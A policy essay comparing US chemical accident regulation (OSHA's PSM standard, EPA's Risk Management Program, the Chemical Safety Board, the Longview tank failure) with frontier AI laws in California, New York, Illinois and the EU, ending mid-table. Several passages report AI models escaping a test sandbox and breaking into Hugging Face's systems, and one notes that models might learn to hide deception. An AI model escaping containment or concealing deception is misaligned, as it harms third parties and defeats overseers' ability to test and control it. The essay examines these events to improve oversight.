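# Chemical accident reporting and investigation as a model for rules on frontier AI developers

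## What the chemical rules and the AI laws require

In the United States, two federal rules and one investigating agency deal with the risk of major accidents at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the Process Safety Management standard (PSM) in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program (RMP). The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates the worst accidents and publishes their causes, but it cannot set safety standards for plants or fine anyone. Both rules and the CSB's work concern process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, as distinct from everyday workplace injuries such as falls.

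Similar duties recently began to apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California and the European Union already require them to document how they handle severe risks and to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Several people who work on AI policy have cited chemical plants as an example of how a dangerous industry should answer to the public.

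Neither chemical rule requires a plant to file its full hazard analysis with the government. The company keeps the analysis and sends EPA a summary plan. A law that required AI developers to file their full analyses would therefore go beyond the chemical rules.

### From Bhopal to the Clean Air Act Amendments

On 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released over 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). OSHA's *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) puts the death toll at more than 2,000, and its preamble gives a short history of what followed.

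OSHA first looked at the American companies that made or used the same chemical. It found that its standards covered routine exposure, such as the vapour a worker breathes over a shift, and equipment for flammable liquids, but none dealt with preventing a sudden large release. In August 1985 a plant at Institute, West Virginia, released two toxic chemicals and injured 135 people, though nobody died. OSHA responded with a trial programme of special inspections in a small part of the industry.

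That trial shaped the later rule more than any single disaster did. OSHA concluded that inspectors had to examine how a company managed its plant as well as the condition of the pipes and tanks. Its report on the trial warned that detailed equipment specifications would not ensure safety, partly because they "tend to freeze technology", and recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production instead. Scholars now call this management-based regulation. The law requires a company to analyse its own risks and plan for them, and mostly leaves the choice of equipment to the company. The AI laws take the same approach. OSHA's concern about detailed specifications applies rather well to AI, since any technical specification for a model would probably be out of date within a year.

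Congress began with a law to inform communities about chemical hazards, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It required EPA to list extremely hazardous substances and set the quantity of each that would trigger emergency planning by states and towns. The law helped communities prepare for a release but did much less to reduce the chance of one.

In 1988 an explosion at the PEPCON plant in Henderson, Nevada, which made the oxidiser ammonium perchlorate, killed two people and injured 350. In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 complex near Houston killed 24 people by OSHA's count (23 by others) and injured 132. An accident at an Arco Chemical plant killed 17 more in July 1990. OSHA proposed its process safety standard that month, and on 15 November the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 became law. The amendments ordered OSHA to finish the standard and listed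 14 duties the standard had to place on employers, from writing operating procedures to investigating every incident that caused or could have caused a major accident. They also ordered EPA to write its own accident-prevention rule and created the Chemical Safety Board.

OSHA published its standard in February 1992, EPA finished its main rule in 1996, and the Board did not begin work until 1998.

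Industry had drafted much of the content of the chemical rules before the government required it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, and the American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice on managing process hazards in 1990. Organization Resources Counselors, a consulting group, recommended to OSHA the management approach that the agency adopted. Leading AI developers likewise wrote voluntary safety frameworks before any legislature required one. This history makes the rules easier to comply with, and it probably also explains why they leave so much to companies' own judgement.

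Congress wrote the chemical law after accidents had killed thousands of people abroad and dozens in the United States. The AI laws came before any comparable loss of life, so their drafters had far fewer accidents to learn from.

### Workers, neighbours and causes

OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* states that Congress made OSHA responsible for protecting workers and EPA responsible for protecting the community and the environment.

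OSHA's standard centres on the process hazard analysis, in which a team systematically studies how a process could fail, what would follow and which safeguards are in place to prevent or limit the harm. The standard also sets requirements for training, maintenance, contractors, reviews before start-up and the control of changes to the plant. Employers must consult their employees on the analysis and let them read it, an unusual right that gives the people closest to the hazard access to a document the government does not routinely receive.

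EPA's rule sorts plants into three tiers by the threat they pose to their surroundings. Most plants covered by both EPA's and OSHA's rules are in the strictest tier, where much of EPA's text is identical to OSHA's. EPA's additional requirements concern effects outside the plant. Under the statute, which the CSB reprints in *Legislative Authority*, a company must estimate how much of a chemical could escape and whom it would reach downwind, evaluate the worst case, list its releases over the past five years and plan an emergency response. It must register the resulting risk management plan with EPA and, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page, resubmit it every five years.

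The third job is finding out why an accident happened. The CSB looks for root causes, the underlying failures in design, management or oversight without which the accident would not have happened. It reports that these are usually deficiencies in safety management systems. It investigates accidents even when no one broke a rule.

The Senate committee that drafted the provision explained why Congress should not leave this work to OSHA and EPA in a report included in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. The committee argued that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents is slow to admit that its own rules were too weak, and that its investigators tend to look for violations and almost ignore causes that no rule forbids. It also doubted that EPA would use its new powers at all without pressure, so it wanted an expert body outside the agency to propose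 rules, to which EPA would have to respond publicly. The model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes but has no regulatory power.

In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Investigators later learned that an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). A finding like that gives investigators reason to look into what the mill's managers knew and decided, whatever the tank regulations require. The Board is investigating the Longview failure on a budget of $14 million a year, OPB (2026) reported, while the White House tries for the sixth time to end the Board's funding.

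Suppose a plant stores enough chlorine to fall under both rules. A team of engineers and operators studies how the chlorine could escape and what would stop it, and the company keeps the study in its files. The company also calculates how far the gas would drift in the worst case and files a summary plan with EPA. If chlorine escapes and kills someone, the company must report it to the Board. Congress ordered a rule requiring such reports in 1990, but the CSB did not issue one, *Accidental Release Reporting*, until 2020. The Board may send a team to investigate. If it does, it eventually publishes the causes and recommends changes, perhaps to the company, EPA or OSHA. The two agencies must reply in writing to recommendations they receive but may refuse them.

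Anyone who uses EPA's Risk Management Program rule as a model should specify which year's version they mean. EPA added requirements for outside audits, a study of safer technologies and root-cause analysis after accidents in 2017, then removed all three in 2019, according to its *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule* page. It tightened the rule again in 2024 and proposed loosening it in February 2026.

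### The AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks they test for and what they will do when they find them. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Its reporting section, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send that office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or these summaries under the state's records law, but will get an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027.

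SB 53's reporting duty does not cover every incident a reader might expect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and New York has already opened a register for them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

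Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has much in common with the other two, but it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every provider of these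 models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Set side by side, the duties look like this:

| Duty | Chemical plants (US) | AI developers (US states) | AI developers (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Yes, for each process | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes, for each model |
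| Filing | Summary plan to EPA | Public framework; confidential summaries in California | Framework and model reports, under the Code |
| Accident report | To the Chemical Safety Board | To the state | To the AI Office |
| Independent investigation | Chemical Safety Board | None | None separate from the regulator |
| Reply to recommendations | EPA and OSHA, in writing | None | None |
| Audit | Mostly by the company itself | Illinois only, from 2028 | Outside model evaluations, under the Code |

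AI law has at least a rough counterpart to the chemical duties that apply before an accident and to the accident report, but less to match what comes after. No state or European AI law provides for an investigator outside the regulator, so there are no investigator's recommendations to answer. However, Illinois's AI law will require a yearly outside audit, which federal law does not require of most chemical plants.

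### Who draws the comparison

Within days of the Hugging Face breach, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Chaudhry asked readers to imagine a chemical company announcing that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. Chaudhry said people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails rather than admire the chemistry. The comparison works well as a complaint about OpenAI's press release, but it gives legislators little to copy.

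Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI were more specific in a Guardian article of 8 September 2026, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They wrote that "when planes crash, trains derail, or chemical plants explode", government experts arrive with legal power to compel evidence. They said no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach, and as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists. Clear triggers would limit when it could open a case, and the law would protect some confidential information.

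Their template is the NTSB, and they mention chemical plants only in the list. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also used an aviation comparison, likening the limits OpenAI set on its outside investigators to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry (Fortune, 2026). But Congress has already tried to copy the NTSB in another industry, by creating the Chemical Safety Board. The NTSB had about 350 staff when the Senate committee studied it, and its origins went back to 1926. A new AI investigator would more likely start small and politically exposed, as the Board did, so the Board's record is probably the better guide to how it would fare.

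In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general as investigators of the breach. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents steers an inquiry toward the model's behaviour and away from the design of the test environment and the decisions of management, which helps the company's defence. The Board's experience supports them, because its investigations often find root causes in management systems.

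Another comparison borrows methods of estimating risk rather than institutions. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. The essay uses the risk matrix, a grid on which refineries plot how likely each accident is against how bad it would be. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. The engineer compares this with the median answer of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, a 5 to 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once.

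The engineer concedes that the figures are not directly comparable, since one is a yearly risk from a single hazard and the other a total for a whole field. Refinery estimates also rest on decades of failure records and on physical models of the equipment. AI developers have nothing equivalent, and by the essay's own account traditional methods mostly fail for smarter-than-human AI. The essay's distinction between evident and hidden failures applies to AI better than the numbers do. A flat tyre is evident, while a flat spare goes unnoticed until the driver needs it. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to conceal deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

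The chemical industry appears to be an uncommon model in this literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It judges nuclear models dominant in AI governance proposals, at least those concerned with catastrophic risk and international security. Where these works turn to domestic safety rules, Hatz names aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as the other industries they use, but not process safety. This is weak evidence that the chemical comparison is rare, because Hatz selected the works for their interest in nuclear matters. Hatz also argues that an analogy can be useful where the two fields differ, because it can show which policies would fail in the new setting.

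The chemical case tests a weaker form of regulation than nuclear power or aviation does. A reactor needs a licence before it runs, and an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. A chemical plant needs no comparable approval of its safety case, and the 1990 amendments say expressly that EPA's accident rule does not by itself oblige a plant to get a Clean Air Act operating permit. A private company may go ahead, provided that it studies its own hazards and acts on what it finds. The American states' AI laws take much the same approach. Both rely on the company because it understands its process better than the regulator does, and both have the weakness that the company has a strong incentive to find its own process safe.

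The chemical system counters that weakness with an investigator independent of both regulators. The Senate committee's old argument on this point closely fits the events of 2026. An inquiry limited to whether OpenAI had broken California's reporting rule would have ended almost immediately, because the rule did not cover the breach.

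## Deciding which plants and which developers are covered

A plant falls under the federal chemical rules when it holds enough of a substance on a government list. EPA's list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, contains 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* has 137 entries, a few of which repeat a chemical under another name. OSHA's standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2020), also applies to flammable gases and liquids as a class, so it can cover flammables that are not on the list.

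Coverage under the AI laws depends on the number of computing operations used to train a model and, under the American laws, also on the developer's revenue. Rules for both the chemical and AI industries have to cover dangerous activities before anything goes wrong, based on facts that a company and a regulator can both check.

### Lists, thresholds and tiers

Each listed substance has its own threshold. For chlorine, OSHA's is 1,500 pounds and EPA's is 2,500. Suppliers commonly ship chlorine in cylinders that hold 2,000 pounds, so a plant with one full cylinder falls under OSHA's standard only, while a plant with two falls under EPA's rule as well. The gap is far wider for methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, which has a threshold of 250 pounds under OSHA's standard and 10,000 under EPA's. The difference is presumably because OSHA protects workers, who may be standing next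 to a leak, while EPA protects people beyond the fence, where the gas would be more diluted.

EPA counts the quantity of a chemical in each process, which can be smaller than the quantity on the whole site. Connected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels placed so that a single release could involve them. A company can therefore stay below the threshold by keeping its stocks small and well apart, which may also be safer. EPA doesn't count farmers' ammonia fertiliser, or chemicals in a laboratory under a qualified person's supervision. The laboratory exemption doesn't cover pilot plants, the small trial versions of a factory that companies build before the real one.

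EPA calls its three tiers Programs and assigns each covered process to one of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 68.10 Applicability*, a process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest, if it meets three conditions:

- In the past five years no release from it has killed or injured anyone offsite, or required an environmental clean-up there.
- Its worst-case release would not reach any place where the public might be, such as a home, school, office or park.
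- The plant has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders.

A process that fails any of these goes to Program 3 if OSHA's standard also applies to it or if it belongs to one of ten industry categories, which include oil refineries and pulp mills. Otherwise, it goes to Program 2.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 68.12 General requirements* sets more demanding duties for each higher Program. A Program 1 plant must calculate its worst-case release, list its recent accidents, coordinate with local responders and certify that it needs no further measures. Program 2 adds a management system, a fuller hazard assessment, a basic set of prevention steps and emergency exercises. Program 3 replaces the basic steps with a prevention programme much like OSHA's, including the process hazard analysis. Plants in all three Programs must file a risk management plan.

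Company size doesn't affect this sorting. A small firm whose worst-case cloud would reach a school has more duties than a multinational whose cloud would reach only an empty field.

### Chemicals missing from the lists

Some chemicals are fairly harmless until they meet another chemical or a process overheats them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 serious American accidents involving these reactive hazards, which killed 108 people over about 20 years. More than half of the accidents involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA process safety rules did not cover, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. That share applies only to reactive accidents, not to chemical accidents in general.

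The U.S. Chemical Safety Board voted 5–0 to recommend new OSHA and EPA standards for reactive hazards. The Board did not think a longer list of chemicals would solve the problem. The danger comes from combinations of chemicals and from the conditions inside a particular process, which a list of single substances does not capture. The Board also rejected relying only on the instability ratings that the National Fire Protection Association gives to individual chemicals.

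On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off a stock of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). EPA's rule required the company to take precautions for the ammonia it kept, but not for the ammonium nitrate. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* recounts that OSHA had mistakenly left ammonium nitrate off its own list of covered chemicals, although the chemical's reactivity would have qualified it.

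EPA's original list included a category for explosives, according to EPA (1994), but the current list covers only toxic and flammable substances. Keeping the old category would probably not have covered the fertiliser at West, because transport rules normally class it as an oxidiser rather than an explosive.

After the West Fertilizer explosion, the Board asked EPA to add the fertiliser to its list, and asked OSHA either to do the same or to strengthen its separate standard on explosives, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report*. The Agricultural Retailers Association objected. It argued in Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized* that a dry solid does not pose an air-release hazard, the main hazard EPA's rule addresses, and that OSHA's standard suits manufacturers rather than a farm-supply distributor like West. The first argument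 has some support in the rule's text, which defines an accidental release as an emission into the air. But the same rule already counts blast damage when a flammable vapour explodes.

EPA's 2017 amendments did not mention ammonium nitrate fertiliser, and EPA told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it planned no immediate action. In March 2019 the Board closed its recommendation, rated EPA's response unacceptable and said it would draft a formal petition, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2019). Anyone may petition EPA to list a substance, and EPA must answer within 18 months, but the petitioner must prove that an accidental release could cause death, injury or serious environmental harm. In February 2023 EPA said it would consider ammonium nitrate in a future action, and the Board reopened the recommendation, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2023).

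By June 2026, 13 years after the ammonium nitrate explosion in West, Texas, EPA still had not added the chemical to the list of substances covered by its accident prevention rule. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA's February proposal to loosen that rule, would not add it. OSHA's list does not include it either.

### The Longview tank

The Longview tank failed on 26 May 2026, releasing about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid that paper mills use to break wood chips down into pulp. The 11 people killed all worked for the mill's owner, Nippon Dynawave, and most were in workshops next to the tank, waiting for their morning meetings. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), a former engineer told investigators that the mill's previous owner had put the tank in the courtyard because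 "that was the available area".

The tank almost certainly fell outside both chemical rules. White liquor is a mixture of water, sodium hydroxide, sodium sulfide and sodium carbonate, none of which is on either agency's list, and the mixture is not a flammable liquid. Marissa Baker, an occupational health researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that white liquor typically falls outside the OSHA and EPA thresholds despite being highly hazardous. EPA's rule could still apply if the tank shared piping with a vessel that held enough of a listed chemical, because EPA would treat the two as one process. The rules may well have covered other parts of the mill, since many pulp mills bleach with chlorine dioxide, which is on both lists. *West Coast chemical emergencies raise questions* (Bellisle and Funk, 2026) reported in the first days that it was unclear whether the mill had to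 follow OSHA's standard, and the Board is still studying which requirements applied.

State inspection rules had the same kind of gap. Washington inspects underground tanks at least every three years because they can contaminate groundwater, but no state agency was responsible for inspecting the tank that failed (Ford, 2026, *WA agencies lacked role inspecting failed chemical tank in Longview mill disaster*). The state's boiler programme covered 303 other objects at the mill, and inspectors had examined them more than 720 times in five years (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2026). The failed tank was neither a boiler nor pressurised, so the programme did not apply to it.

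The company knew about the danger. The contractor who judged the tank unfit in July 2025 had found that its lower walls were thinner than the safe minimum and recommended repairs. Inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 also found the walls too thin. The company did not repair the walls or reduce the amount of liquid in the tank. According to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026), the company's president, Matt Peerboom, said the Board's account left out important facts about what the company had done and when. The Board expects to publish its final report in spring 2027.

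Coverage under OSHA's standard would probably have improved the 11 workers' chances, but it is hard to say by how much. The mill would have been legally required to correct equipment that was outside acceptable limits before using it again, or to take steps to keep it safe in the meantime. Its hazard analysis would also have had to consider where the plant put its equipment and its people. But coverage would not have given managers much new information about the walls, and they had already failed to follow an industry standard that was in the company's own procedures.

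### The general duty clause

Congress expected the lists to have gaps. The general duty clause of the Clean Air Act applies to anyone who produces, handles or stores a listed chemical "or any other extremely hazardous substance", in any quantity. They must identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the harm if a release happens. Under EPA's rule, the list does not limit this duty, and the 2026 proposal would not change it.

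The clause does not require plants to file anything, so EPA has no register of the plants subject only to the general duty and no plans from them. It may learn that such a plant exists when a neighbour complains or there is an explosion. The statute also bars private citizens from suing to enforce the clause, so enforcement depends on EPA, which may not know which plants to inspect.

Workplace law has a similar duty. Washington's version requires employers to address recognised hazards, and the state used it after Longview. In November 2026 the state cited 75 violations and fined the company about $9.2 million, more than three times the state's previous record for workplace safety, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026). Forty-three of the citations were for the 43 weeks the company kept using the tank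 after the first report. The company had 15 working days to appeal. OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) reported that the state is also referring the case for possible criminal prosecution.

The state could be so precise because the American Petroleum Institute publishes a standard for inspecting and repairing tanks, API 653. It requires the owner of a tank with walls thinner than the safe minimum to repair it, reduce its load or retire it. The general duty made the company responsible for the hazard, and investigators could use API 653 to establish what a responsible company would have done.

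### Computing power and revenue

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A covered developer counts as "large" and has more duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's main duties also start at $500 million in revenue.

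The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national tiers and override the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

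| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations | Reports on new models; incident reports |
| SB 53, large developers | Also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 training operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Registration; safety framework; yearly independent audit |
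| FRONTIER Act, very large | Also $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 training operations, or by Commission decision | Evaluation; risk reduction; security; incident reports |

The main advantage of a computing power threshold, as with a chemical threshold, is that a developer can tell in advance whether it applies. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before the run begins, but may not discover what the model can do until months later. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies whose models are unlikely to be the most capable.

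Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is harder to defend as a measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, the usual example, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. If such a company crossed California's computing threshold, it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting spending, but its upper tiers also require some revenue. EPA's tiers depend on who would be hurt in the worst case, and no American AI law has an equivalent.

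### Two hard cases

A chemical plant gets no exemption for making a chemical it never sells. SB 53 similarly covers developers from the training stage. A large developer must address internal use of its models in its framework, but it does not have to publish a report on a model until it releases that model. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even internal use of a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. However, covering a developer does not guarantee a report, as with the Hugging Face breach, which was driven by a model used only internally.

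It is less clear what European law covers. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover tests in which AI agents escaped and attacked other systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

The Act gives the Commission two possible arguments against applying the exemption. The weaker one is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's computers is certainly no longer in a simulation. The difficulty is that the developer never set out to run a real-world test. The stronger argument is that providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a requirement that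 would mean little if everything before release were exempt. This argument works best against a company whose model is already on the European market, and less well when the model in question never reaches that market.

EPA's laboratory exemption suggests a way to avoid this problem. It exempts bench-scale work but not pilot-plant work, where an accident could hurt people outside the facility. An AI law could likewise exempt small experiments and academic work while covering tests of any model above the computing threshold.

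The other hard case is a model below the computing threshold that has a dangerous skill, such as helping someone to make a pathogen. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover its developer because of that model, whatever its test results. This gap should widen as better training methods achieve the same skill with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a skill that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26, the threshold, in two years. The FRONTIER Act apparently lets regulators raise the threshold but not lower it, although lowering it would help close this gap.

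California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

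The chemical lists account for differences in danger better than a single computing threshold for all AI models does. EPA's thresholds for toxic substances range from 500 pounds for phosgene to 20,000 for chloroform, so a more dangerous chemical can trigger the rule in a much smaller amount. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a second threshold, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's rules are more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk after looking at its capabilities and reach.

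Legislators could also copy the way EPA sorts plants. Every covered plant, including those in Program 1, must calculate its worst-case release, and the result helps determine its other duties. An AI law could require a short set of danger tests for any model trained with more than a fairly low amount of computing power, and reserve the heavier duties for developers whose models do badly. Developers would have a reason to test leniently, so the law would have to specify the tests, much as EPA specifies the worst-case calculation.

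### Would a general duty work for AI?

An AI general duty would require anyone who develops or runs a model capable of severe harm to identify the hazards and take the steps needed to prevent harm, whatever the model's size and wherever it runs. On paper, that closes both gaps, because the duty would cover small but dangerous models below the computing threshold and models that are never released. Legislators would not have to guess which technical measure will track danger in five years. Longview also suggests that such a duty can carry serious penalties when the company's own records show what managers knew. AI developers produce such records whenever they test a model and write up the results.

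However, developers might not know what the duty required of them. Washington's investigators could rely on API 653, which explains how to calculate the minimum thickness of a tank wall. AI has no equally settled standard, and experts disagree about which test result should require a developer to withdraw a model. A regulator would have to persuade a court, with hindsight, that the hazard was recognised and that a workable remedy existed. Cautious developers might hold back harmless models, while reckless ones released theirs and risked a penalty. Enforcement would also tend to come late, as it did at Longview, where the fine came six months after the deaths.

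I think the objection defeats a broad duty for now, but not a narrow one.

 

A narrow duty would apply once a developer's own tests, staff or contractors had found a severe hazard. The developer would have to fix the model, restrict its use or withdraw it, which are roughly the choices that API 653 gives the owner of a tank whose walls are too thin. It would also have to report the hazard and its response to the regulator, which the chemical clause does not require. A court could enforce this duty without deciding what counts as safe in general, because the developer's own finding would trigger it. A developer that never looked for hazards would escape the duty, so the law would also have to require developers to look for them.

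## Carrying out the hazard analysis

OSHA's standard centres on process hazard analysis, a team study that predates the standard. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) traces it to a 1949 American military procedure. In 1963, three people at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries spent several months analysing the design of a new phenol plant, and their approach grew into the best-known method in use today.

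AI developers test their models heavily before release, but these tests mostly show what a model can do. A hazard analysis examines how harm could occur and what would happen if the safeguard against it failed.

### What the standard asks for

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the company to write down what it knows about the process before the analysis begins, including the chemistry, the largest stock it intends to hold, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the relief system that lets excess pressure out. The company must give the team all of this information, even trade secrets, though it may ask members to sign confidentiality agreements.

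The company can then choose among six named methods or use an equivalent. In a what-if study, the team asks questions such as "what if the pump stops?", and in a checklist study it compares the plant with a list of known hazards. A third method combines the two. Failure mode and effects analysis examines the equipment piece by piece. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of the design.

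The team needs expertise in both engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the process being analyzed, and one must know the analysis method being used. An engineer who knows how a valve should behave may need an operator to point out that it sticks in cold weather.

The analysis must cover:

- the hazards of the process and the location of equipment and buildings
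- earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic
- the controls, such as alarms, and what follows if they fail
- human factors, such as a confusing control panel
- the range of possible effects on workers, in a "qualitative evaluation"

Because of that last phrase, a plant can comply without estimating any probabilities. The standard also sets no level of risk at which a plant must stop. EPA's worst-case calculation does not include how likely the release is, either.

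OSHA is stricter about what happens to the findings. The company must deal with them promptly, record what it will do, set a written schedule and tell affected workers about the changes. Miller and Lakhani explain that, under OSHA's enforcement directive, the company may reject a recommendation if it shows in writing that the analysis contained factual errors, that workers do not need the measure, that another measure would protect them well enough, or that the recommendation is infeasible. Expense is not one of these grounds, although a company might argue that a very costly measure is infeasible.

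A qualified team must update the analysis at least every five years. The company must keep every version, and a record of how it resolved each recommendation, for the life of the process. After an accident, an investigator can use these records to find out what the team foresaw and how long the company took to act.

### Reviewing changes before making them

Because a plant can change a great deal in five years, the standard also requires "management of change". Before altering its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, a company must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must approve it. Workers must be trained in the change before the altered process starts up. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original design specification.

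The company has to review a change before making it, even if the change turns out to be harmless. OSHA guidance calls the requirement "prospective" and gives the example of a plant that raises its throughput, which sends more material through the same equipment and may leave the relief system too small. Before any dangerous chemical enters the process at a new plant, the company must also conduct a review to confirm that it has done the hazard analysis and resolved the resulting recommendations.

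AI developers change their products far more often than chemical companies do, by retraining models, rewriting their standing instructions and connecting them to new tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that evaluators may test a model with less computing power or weaker tools than it will later have. A test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody alters the model. Under a management-of-change rule, a developer that wanted to give a model access to the web would first have to either explain in writing why the earlier results still held or test again.

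"Replacement in kind" would be hard to define for AI models. A new pump can be checked against a specification, but no specification guarantees that a retrained model will behave like the old one. Reviewing every small adjustment would also overwhelm the reviewers. A workable rule would probably list the changes that need review, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or further training above a set amount.

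### A worked example

Suppose a pipe carries chlorine gas from a storage vessel to a reactor, and an automatic valve adjusts the flow to keep the reactor's pressure steady. A HAZOP team starts from the intended flow and applies each guide word to it.

| Guide word | Possible cause | What could follow | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The storage vessel runs empty | The reaction stops partway | Low-flow alarm |
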